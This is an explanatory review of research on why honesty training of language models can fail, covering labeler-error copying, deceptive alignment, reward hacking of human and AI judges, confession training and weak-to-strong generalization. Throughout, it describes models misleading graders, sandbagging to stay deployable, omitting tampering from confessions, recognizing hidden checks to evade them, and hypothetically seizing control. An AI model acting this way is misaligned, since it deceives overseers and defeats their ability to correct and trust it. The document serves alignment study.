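*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied questions that a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion. A few attention heads, the components that move information between words, pick up the opinion several layers before the model retrieves its answer, and the opinion then biases what the model retrieves. If this changes the model's own belief, its answer is wrong but not dishonest.

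### How deceptive alignment differs

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term deceptive alignment for a more strategic failure. A deceptively aligned model has an objective of its own and behaves as its developers want so that training won't change that objective. Two of the paper's conditions have no equivalent in the code example:

- The objective must extend across parameter updates. Otherwise, the model has no reason to influence how training changes it.
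- The model must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Otherwise, it has no reason to give up anything now for a later gain.

Human-belief prediction can begin with labels that penalize the truth, and training favors it because it matches more labels. Deceptive alignment begins with an objective that training might remove. A deceptively aligned model may match just as many labels, but it does so to protect that objective. When training ends, the human-belief predictor continues to report what people would believe, while the deceptively aligned model may change its behavior once it judges that nobody can modify it.

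Better labels reduce the advantage of predicting human belief, but they don't remove the motive for deceptive alignment. A model that is trying to keep training from changing its objective can match perfect labels just as it can match faulty ones.

Christiano's instrumental policy covers a third possibility, that a model games the loss for its own sake. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the policy as closely related to deceptive alignment, but Christiano says he is often considering models that are "intrinsically motivated" to game the loss, rather than ones that do so to gain influence.

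All these models would copy a labeler's predictable mistake. The table shows how their answers could differ in other situations, assuming each model understands them.

| Situation | Human-belief predictor | Model that games the loss for its own sake | Model that games the loss to gain influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labeler's mistaken answer determines the loss | Labeler's belief | Labeler's belief | Labeler's belief |
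| A sensor unknown to the labeler determines the loss | Labeler's belief | Truth | Truth |
| Training has ended for good | Labeler's belief | Hard to predict | Whatever serves its goal |

*Scheming AIs* (2023) similarly distinguishes between models that game training as an end in itself, models that game it to gain power, and models that don't game it. A simple human-belief predictor belongs in the third group because its answers don't depend on how training works.

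### Cotra's training game

Ajeya Cotra, one of ARC's coauthors, has argued that labeling errors could also produce a strategic model. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), she imagines a company that trains a model named Alex with human feedback on many kinds of tasks. Alex becomes able to do scientific research on its own, and the company takes only basic safety precautions.

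Cotra expects Alex to "play the training game", meaning that it would make its behavior look as good as possible to its evaluators and knowingly disregard their intentions whenever that earned more reward.

Cotra's first reason for this is labeler error. If evaluators are wrong and Alex knows better, an honest answer will predictably get less reward than the answer they believe. For example, a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would get more reward by hiding that the Earth goes around the Sun. Cotra would be very surprised if today's engineers had no comparable blind spots. More thoughtful evaluators would correct some mistakes, but Alex could still gain by exploiting their remaining biases.

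Cotra's argument also implies a break point of zero. Honesty can at best get as much reward as playing the training game, and only if the training data contain no situation in which Alex could realize that dishonesty would get more.

Unlike a simple human-belief predictor, Alex has a high degree of situational awareness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes this as a model's skill at recognizing which knowledge is relevant to itself and its circumstances, and using that knowledge to choose actions. Models can have this skill to different degrees. A highly aware model knows that it is a machine learning system, how people probably trained it, how its supervisors will respond to its behavior, and how people might deploy copies of it.

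A human-belief predictor needs only a small part of the information a scheming model would need. It must predict what certain people believe, but it doesn't have to represent that those people are supervising it.

Ngo and colleagues also describe "situationally-aware reward hacking", in which a model usually behaves as intended but exploits flaws in the feedback when it predicts that no one will notice. One of their examples is agreeing with a supervisor's stated views regardless of the truth. A human-belief predictor could also agree in this way without any understanding of the feedback, so the agreement alone doesn't show that a model is strategic.

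TurnTrout, commenting on Cotra's article, questions whether training would select for reward-seeking. TurnTrout argues that an agent that knows how to get more reward won't pursue it unless it already wants reward, and gives the example of neuroscientists, who know that stimulating the brain can produce intense reward but don't wire up their own brains. Cotra replies that the selection comes from gradient descent, and that the claim is about behavior and leaves open what the model ultimately values.

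Honesty training can select for predicting human belief without a scheming or strategic model, because it can strengthen a process that outputs people's beliefs even if the model never considers reward.

Labeler error also explains only the beginning of Cotra's scenario. Cotra doesn't regard white lies to evaluators as an existential threat in themselves, and notes that employees and consultants tell such lies all the time. The danger comes later, when many copies of Alex work with little effective supervision and could get more reward by seizing control. A system that only predicts an engineer's verdicts has no reason to seize control.

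The two failures could still be connected. In a reply to another commenter, Cotra expects situational awareness to develop fairly early and training to push a model toward gaming once it has enough of that awareness. The same labeling errors could therefore favor predicting human belief at first and a strategic model later.

### Can models foresee human mistakes?

A model can know much more than its labelers and still be bad at predicting what they will get wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 language models to estimate how difficult people found test questions in reading, writing, mathematics and medicine. The medical set contained 667 licensing exam questions, each answered by over 300 medical students. The models saw the correct answers, so they only had to judge the difficulty.

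The average rank correlation between the models' estimates and the real difficulty was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. It ranged from 0.13 in medicine to 0.41 in mathematics. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. Asking the models to imagine weak, average or strong students had inconsistent effects, but averaging the estimates from all the prompts raised the overall correlation to 0.35.

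*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which models weaker at mathematics reproduced students' performance better than stronger models. A model that gets nearly everything right may struggle to imitate someone who makes more mistakes.

Models also have trouble predicting individuals' opinions. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared six models with 391 people in the UK who gave their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. The models received each person's demographic and personality details. None reliably reproduced people's initial views, or how those views changed when the models had to start from their own guesses about the initial views.

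All these experiments tested what models could do from a prompt. Honesty training would adjust a model on thousands of its labelers' answers, which should make it much better at predicting them. Labelers' mistakes can also follow simple rules, such as approving a summary when most of its sentences are right. The experiments suggest that a model may start training with little ability to foresee labeling errors, but they don't show how much it would learn from training.

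This ability is the q in the formula for the break point. If s stays at 0.01, raising q from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the break point from about 9% to 1.2%. In the invented medical example with a disagreement rate of 3%, the labels start to favor predicting human belief when q passes about 0.32. This can happen even if the model learns no more medicine and the doctors make no more mistakes.

The failure depends both on what the model knows that its labelers don't and on how well it understands them. Understanding the labelers takes skill at modeling people, which isn't in itself strategic capability. A teacher who can predict students' mistakes, for example, may use that knowledge only to prevent them.

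### What strategic capability adds

A strategic model could look for errors that a simpler predictor would miss. If only a few training labels contain a certain kind of mistake, a predictor that relies on patterns in the labels may not learn to predict it. A strategic model might predict it from knowledge of the labeling process. For example, it could reason that labelers who are paid by the question won't open a long attachment, even if it has never seen the resulting mistake in the labels.

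A strategic model could also predict fewer labeler errors that don't occur, which would lower the break point further. Strategic capability can therefore make honesty training fail with labels that would otherwise be good enough. If training rewards a model for its answers, the model might also cause labeler errors by writing answers that mislead the people grading them.

Strategic capability also makes the failure harder to detect. Suppose developers secretly place a second camera in the SmartVault and use it to check some of the reporter's answers. A simple human-belief predictor will repeat the labelers' mistakes, so the check will expose it. A strategic model might recognize the check and answer truthfully. Ngo and colleagues warn that penalizing the misbehavior developers catch may teach a model which misbehavior goes unnoticed.

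Even perfect training labels might not make a strategic model honest. Christiano and colleagues point out that a sufficiently powerful model may know whether a question could plausibly have appeared in its training data. If it reasons about how to get a low loss, it might answer honestly whenever the question could be part of training and behave very differently when it couldn't.

This failure does not require a scheming or strategic model. Predictable labeling errors can start it, so a model could pass every test for scheming and still have learned to repeat its labelers' mistakes. Strategic capability can make the failure worse, and it can cause dishonesty by itself even when the labels are perfect.

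## Do error rates change when the model is rewarded for its answers?

Honesty training on fixed labels compares the model's answer with one written beforehand, so the model cannot change the label. In reinforcement learning, the labeler instead grades answers that the model writes. Typically, the model answers each question several times, the grader gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers that scored above average more likely. Over thousands of questions, the model shifts toward whatever answers the grader tends to approve.

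The grader's error rate depends partly on the model's answers, which rewards can change. A teacher who always overlooks one algebra mistake will make more grading errors as that mistake becomes more common in the class. Rewards can also reduce errors, because graders read the answer before they judge it, and a clear explanation might convince a grader who would otherwise have given the wrong label.

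### How training can raise the error rate

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and cannot find the answers to the other 40. On those 40, it initially gives a plain wrong answer 90% of the time and a convincing one 10% of the time. The grader approves every right answer, 10% of the plain wrong answers and 90% of the convincing ones.

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior. The ideal outcome of training is then

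p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where p_old(y) and p_new(y) are the probabilities of an answer y before and after training, r(y) is its average reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. If approval earns 1 and β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a convincing wrong answer over a plain one by exp(0.8/0.2), or about 55. Those odds go from 1 to 9 against to about 6 to 1 in favor.

| Per 100 questions | Before training | After training |
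|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Convincing wrong answers | 4 | 34 |
| Plain wrong answers | 36 | 6 |
| Answers the grader approves | 67 | 91 |
| Share of wrong answers the grader approves | 18% | 79% |

The grader's mistakes rise from about 7 per 100 answers to 31, although neither the model nor the grader has learned any new facts about the questions. A developer who measured the grader's error rate only before training would underestimate the rate after training by more than a factor of four.

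The model might believe its convincing wrong answers, so the example doesn't show that training has made it dishonest.

### People who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in human graders. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to imitate human judgments and use it to grade the attempts, because having people grade every one would cost too much.

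In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote Python programs. After training, 35 people judged the arguments, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests.

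For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used one reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and another that imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for programs that passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

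| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Share of all judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. The graders spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they hadn't become careless.

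After training, the reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas the original model's typically failed the first one. This doesn't require the model to understand the students, because a reward for passing easy tests produces programs that pass easy tests, and the students also relied on easy tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

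### A challenge to the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts. They found that the training program for the reading task cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were never given the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, the model chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

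They then reran this one setting with the full passages, a newer model that could read them, and step-by-step reasoning. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the new model but the original shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose, so part of the original result may have depended on the older model.

For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the training program had cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It had also limited solutions to 384 tokens, or word fragments, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They didn't rerun that task or repeat the human study. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real graders also lack the time to check long documents. Chandna and colleagues replied that the original paper never mentions this.

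The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but people did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers. If the cuts left the model unable to find most of the answers, the reading task closely resembles the 40 impossible questions in the example above. In that case, the model could earn more reward only by being more persuasive, so graders' errors grew even though the model knew no more than they did. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models that hide what they know.

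Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found signs of this incentive in a different setting. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and also produced more unverified claims and more "paltering" (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

### AI graders that approve plausible errors

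Later experiments mostly use AI graders, which cost less and allow many more training runs. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer school-level math questions, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on those judgments. The share of answers the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. The share of wrong answers it approved rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded true correctness instead, the approval rate no longer outpaced accuracy.

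Zhou expresses the gap between approval and accuracy as

gap = (1 − A)f − Am

where A is the model's accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that the grader approves, and m is the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap can't exceed 1 − A, because a model that is always right gives the grader nothing to approve by mistake. Zhou had kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning step by step. With reasoning allowed, the model started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about 9 points.

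This complicates the idea that failure depends on how far the model's knowledge exceeds its graders'. Wrongly approved answers can increase most where the model is often wrong. A model that knows far more than its graders makes fewer mistakes for them to miss, so the main danger is that they reject its correct answers.

Zhou's judge could have done better, since it could solve 93% of the questions on its own. It still approved 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer before judging, but only 1.2% when made to write down its own answer before comparing. The same method made a weaker judge worse at checking computer programs, because most of the programs it wrote itself were wrong. The method therefore helps when a judge overlooks errors it is able to catch, but not when it can't solve the problem itself.

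Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately created such a gap in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math, with the weaker Flash Lite as its judge. The model started slightly below the judge's accuracy of about 66% and soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge.

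They also trained the model to criticize solutions, so the judge could read an argument against each answer. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers, and it lasted much longer. However, the critic needed a word limit, because in early trials without one it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length.

The capability gap between model and judge may matter less than the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared 12 pairings of models and judges. Judges with more of this ability before training ended up less deeply fooled, with a correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the capability gap was only −0.30, and its margin of error included zero. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable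 LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests that it also matters whether the judge reasons before giving a score. Models exploited judges that didn't, while models trained with reasoning judges also improved according to a much larger judge that took no part in training.

### Which mistakes carry over to new questions

A grader's mistake affects honesty more if the model applies it to questions the grader has never seen. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An approved answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

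In one test, an arbitrary rule approved 35% of wrong answers, chosen with no pattern that a model could learn. After training, it approved about 84% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorized which ones the rule approved. On new questions, the rule still approved about 35% of wrong answers. Grading errors like these can become very common in training and do little harm elsewhere.

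Errors that followed a pattern did carry over. One AI judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B responded "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly. None of these questions had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked that phrase, the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. In a separate test, changing only the verdicts on those 12 training answers raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

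"I don't know" was false in these cases, so the reward had trained the model to withhold knowledge. The judge had given "Rome" a 96% chance of being the right capital for the Roman Republic, but Yue and Vance had set it to approve only answers it rated above about 98%, to teach the model caution. A grader can therefore teach a model to hide what it knows even when both believe the same answer.

### Rewarding a separate confession

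One response is to stop relying on a single reward to cover everything. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

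A separate AI judge rewards the confession only for being accurate and complete. The reward for the main answer stays the same whatever the confession admits, so a model that cheats on a programming test can keep its reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. The judge sees the request, the answer and the confession, but not the model's hidden reasoning or any record of whether the model complied.

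OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That average includes cases in which the model behaved well, so it isn't the share of misbehavior that went unconfessed. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news summary of the research, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehavior in 11 of 12 evaluations. Across five tests for made-up facts, it made something up and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and made something up without admitting it in 2.9%, so it admitted about 93% of its fabrications. It also confessed to making something up when it hadn't in 11% of cases.

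### Why might honesty be the easiest route?

The confession judge makes mistakes too, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that the model usually won't need to. Let v be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission, and f the chance that it accepts a false denial. A true admission earns more reward on average than a false denial whenever v is greater than f, even if the judge is easy to fool.

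They compare this with a hard programming task where an honest attempt has a 10% chance of success and cheating has a 50% chance, so cheating has the higher expected reward. But if the judge would also believe a false denial half the time, admitting to the cheating is the better strategy as long as it has more than a 50% chance of convincing the judge. They expect this to be easy, since the model can show how it cheated, and the judge only has to check one specific claim rather than search the whole answer for problems.

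An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports them. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, but the confessions became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

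A reporter that predicted what the judge believed before reading the confession would have written that the sentences had the right length. The model instead told the judge something the judge had missed. Fixed labels can't reward this, because they don't change when a reporter points out a mistake. However, the same training would also reward a reporter that predicts what the judge will accept after reading the confession, and in this experiment that reporter would be just as honest.

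Most of the failures OpenAI reports came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model didn't notice. Barak and colleagues add that a model might honestly answer every question in the confession form and still leave out a problem that none of the questions covered.

### The dispute over confessions

A critic in the forum discussion of Barak and colleagues' article applied the argument about human-belief predictors to confessions. The critic argued that a model that predicts what the judge wants to hear is rewarded wherever a truthful model would be, and also where the judge is wrong. The critic's only hope was that honesty starts with an advantage, but the critic doubted that it does, because models spend most of their early training predicting what people write and almost none reporting on their own internal workings.

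One of the article's authors replied that a model that could perfectly predict what the judge would let it get away with might well learn to say it. But a model that sometimes guesses wrong is safer telling the truth, because the judge is very unlikely to reject an admission backed by evidence. Another participant added that developers can vary the situations and the monitoring, so that a model predicting the judge has to guess what the judge can see, which an honest model doesn't need to know.

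This reply doesn't fully answer the critic, because a cautious predictor would depart from the truth only where it was confident the judge would err. Its stronger point is that judges almost always accept true admissions. If v is close to 1, a false denial can at best match the reward for honesty. The critic's argument therefore applies only where the judge rejects a true report, or where leaving something out is safer than explaining it.

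Another commenter described such a case. Suppose a model has subtly tampered with a measurement. If it confesses only to minor problems, the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the omission. If it explains the tampering, there is a 5% chance that the judge won't understand and will mark the confession as inaccurate. With a reward of 1 for a confession that passes and 0 for one that fails, leaving out the tampering earns 0.999 on average, and admitting it earns 0.95.

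The commenter suggested a bonus for confessing to something serious. In this example, a bonus of about 0.05 would be enough, but it would have to be about 4 if the judge had only a 20% chance of understanding the explanation. A bonus that large could encourage a model to invent serious offenses. The authors said they were giving the judge more computing power and adding a heavy penalty for failing to report tampering. If the judge catches only one omission in a thousand, the penalty would have to be about 49 times the normal reward to make admitting the tampering worthwhile.

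A third commenter doubted that checking confessions is generally easier than checking answers. An admission points the judge to something specific, but a confession that everything is fine is as hard to verify as the original work. Developers could plant subtle opportunities to cheat, so that the judge knows what a full confession should contain, and hope that the honesty spreads to cheating they didn't set up.

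### What would settle it?

The two views predict different results in experiments that researchers could run.

| Experiment | If honesty is the easiest route | If training favors predicting the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Train copies of a model with judges that overlook different things | The copies confess to the same things | Each copy leaves out what its own judge overlooks |
| Give the model a way to misbehave that it understands and the judge doesn't | The model explains the misbehavior | The model reports minor problems or none |
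| Continue training with the same imperfect judge | Omissions become rarer | Omissions that the judge can't detect become more common |
| Examine the omissions that remain | The model usually didn't know it had misbehaved | The model's activations often show that it did |

The word-count experiment fits the authors' prediction for longer training, but the judge could easily verify the model's admissions in that experiment. Their finding that most failures came from confusion also fits, although it depends on distinguishing a confused model from one that has learned what to leave out.

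A result from Yue and Vance suggests otherwise. They compared models trained with different judges, looking at right answers that one judge rejected and the other accepted. In 43 of 44 comparisons, the model whose judge rejected such answers refused them more often on new questions, which means the models had learned their own judges' errors. But these judges graded factual answers and had no evidence to read, so confession judges might be easier to correct.

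OpenAI's follow-up tests also gave mixed results. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training and found that, in most tests, the model became more likely to admit misbehavior clearly. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, it became less likely to do so. The model was told that developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases the researchers inspected, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

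The critic's view could explain this, because a judge can check a wrong answer more easily than a motive. The model might also have no access to its own motive. The authors replied in the discussion that finding out why a model did something usually takes a further experiment, such as running the same test without the warning about deployment. Another participant was more concerned that the untrained model had done better on this test, and feared that confession training might make some kinds of misconduct harder to find.

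Later work suggests that developers can't count on honest reporting unless training covers it directly. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, started from a small model that already admitted some of its failures on arithmetic puzzles. They trained it 20 times with a reward for solving the puzzles and none for admitting failure. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Ten runs that continued from the same halfway point and differed only in random sampling produced models that admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. No grader penalized admissions, so honesty can drift without any labeling errors.

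In *Spilling the Beans*, models trained to admit factual mistakes also became more likely to reveal hidden objectives, even when told to conceal them. That training used prepared admissions and no judge, so it doesn't show whether a model rewarded by an imperfect judge would learn to confess only what the judge can understand.

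## Do trained models copy their supervisors' errors?

To test whether a model copies mistakes it could have corrected, researchers need labelers who know less than the model and an answer key to check both against. Questions that people reliably get wrong seldom have a trustworthy key, so researchers often use a small language model as the labeler instead. A larger model then trains on the small model's labels.

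Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran this test at OpenAI on models from the GPT-4 family, which spanned a ten-million-fold range of computing power. Each experiment involves three models:

- The supervisor is a small model that learns a task from correct answers and then labels new questions.
- The student is a larger model that trains only on the supervisor's labels.
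- The ceiling is another copy of the larger model, trained on correct answers.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which named 56.6% of test pictures correctly. The student reached 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 41.5% of the gap. A student that predicted its supervisor perfectly would make all the same mistakes and recover 0% of the gap. A student could also recover 0% by making different mistakes, so a low recovery rate alone doesn't prove copying.

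Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Recovers less |
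| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little benefit |

The last task is the least informative about truth, because its answer key consists of people's preferences.

### Letting the student disagree

To discourage students from copying wrong labels, Burns and colleagues tried mixing the student's own answer into the label:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's current answer

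The formula treats the student's current answer as a firm yes or no. The weight on that answer, α, rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others over the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 10% and a large student's current answer is "yes", the target for "yes" at full weight is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.775. Training then strengthens the student's answer even though the supervisor favored "no".

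This "confidence loss" raised the median share of the gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. Students also repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, which makes sense because it also reinforces the student's own mistakes.

A simpler remedy was to keep only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% correct. The filter in *Trust Functions*, which used the supervisor's activations, was more useful.

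EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the experiment using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. The Llama model beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but its average benefit was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit with models of roughly these sizes.

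EleutherAI explains the students' success much as the accounting in bits would. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts out more biased toward the truth than toward those rules. If this is right, these experiments mostly measure the truthful reporter's initial advantage.

### Do larger students copy more?

With ordinary training, students often agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right, so they must have shared some of the supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that shares none of its mistakes can agree with it on at most 70% of questions. If they agree on 80%, the student shares at least a third of the mistakes.

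Larger students shared fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. This seems to contradict the claim that a wider knowledge gap favors copying.

But a small student may share a mistake because it doesn't know the right answer. The invented figures below, for a supervisor that makes 30 mistakes, show how this can hide an increase in copying.

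| | Small student | Large student |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes it would have made anyway | 20 | 6 |
| Mistakes it could have avoided | 10 | 24 |
| Avoidable mistakes that it copies | 4 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Total shared with the supervisor | 24 (80%) | 18 (60%) |

The large student shares fewer of its supervisor's mistakes in total but copies more of those it could have avoided. Agreement figures can't separate avoidable shared mistakes from unavoidable ones. To isolate the avoidable ones, researchers would have to look only at questions that the ceiling model answers correctly.

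Changes in accuracy during training give more direct evidence of copying. On the chatbot-preference task, students only slightly larger than their supervisors usually kept improving throughout training. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Each example was new to these students, so they were learning a pattern in the errors rather than memorizing individual wrong labels, and they began to get wrong some answers they had earlier gotten right.

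Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on this task and 15 more on the language questions. Developers couldn't choose that moment in practice, because they would need the correct answers to find it.

When the gap was wide, therefore, the larger students in these experiments began with more correct answers but could also lose more of them through long training on faulty labels. The net effect differed between language questions and chess.

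Copying also depends on how well the student can predict its supervisor's errors, which is q in the formula for the break point. A larger model is better at science or chess, but it may be poor at predicting a particular small model's errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models have difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors from limited data.

### Errors that are easy to imitate

If predictability matters, two sets of labels with the same error rate should have different effects. Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They represented each science question as a long list of numbers taken from a language model's activations. Each supervisor received only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 numbers. The student received the whole list, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly.

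Students barely improved on supervisors whose errors were predictable. When the labels were equally accurate but the errors were random, students became substantially more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers added random errors to the labels of the supervisor that read 300 numbers. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the added errors, so training had removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

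In the next experiment, full language models were trained on labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. The students learned the mistakes much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest questions than when a small model had made them. When the errors were random, the students often kept improving until training ended.

In the most extreme test, each question included a sentence that stated the supervisor's answer as an opinion and asked what the student thought. The average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Even with the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%. The students had the same knowledge and the labels had the same errors, but the labels had become trivial to predict.

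This result is the clearest support for the argument about training loss, because q is 1 and s is 0, so the break point is zero. Copying is also unusually easy here, because the student only has to repeat a word from the question, whereas a model trained on human labels has to work out what the labeler would miss.

### Are human errors easier to copy?

Human errors are probably easier for a large model to copy than a small model's errors, but harder than an answer written into the question. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people think and say, because those models are trained on human text. Large models get no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes, so Burns and colleagues warn that their results may look better than those from training on human labels would.

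"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives another reason for caution. GPT-4 had probably read the answers to many of the test questions, or to similar ones, so the labels only had to bring out something that people had already written down. A model that discovers facts unknown to anyone would have no such text to learn from. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because its student had learned from unlabeled pictures and still recovered 41.5% of the gap. It doesn't address the concern about human errors, because the errors in its labels came from AlexNet.

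Current models aren't automatically good at predicting human mistakes. For example, they did poorly at estimating which exam questions people find difficult. But an earlier experiment found that even a small model can learn patterns in human errors.

*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* used tweets in which 17 experts had marked each word's part of speech. Online workers had later marked the same words, which gave the researchers a supply of real human mistakes. They created training sets with eight error rates between 0% and 20% and trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on them.

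The model's true accuracy stayed high when the errors were random but fell linearly as the rate of human errors rose. Its accuracy measured against faulty test labels appeared to improve, so a developer who tested the model on the same kind of labels used to train it would have thought it was getting better.

Human errors were also harder to detect than random errors. The model's loss was very high on random errors, but its losses on human errors overlapped heavily with its losses on correct labels. Discarding high-loss labels would therefore miss many human errors.

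The experiment doesn't show that DeBERTa copied errors against its better judgment, because it may not have known the right tags.

### A student inherits what it can represent

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which errors a simple student inherits. Their basic student fits the labels as closely as it can, using a fixed set of features. The supervisor's error then has two parts. The student's features can express one part, e₁, but not the other, e₂. Measured as average squared errors,

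supervisor's error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

student's error = A + ‖e₁‖²

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits all of e₁ and none of e₂, so it beats its supervisor only if ‖e₂‖² is greater than A. For example, a labeler might misread questions in an ornate font. A student that receives only the plain text can't learn when this happens.

Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. These numbers follow if A is 2 and the supervisor's error splits into parts of 4 and 1. The student's error is 3 (2 + 1) if it can express only the smaller part and 6 (2 + 4) if it can express only the larger.

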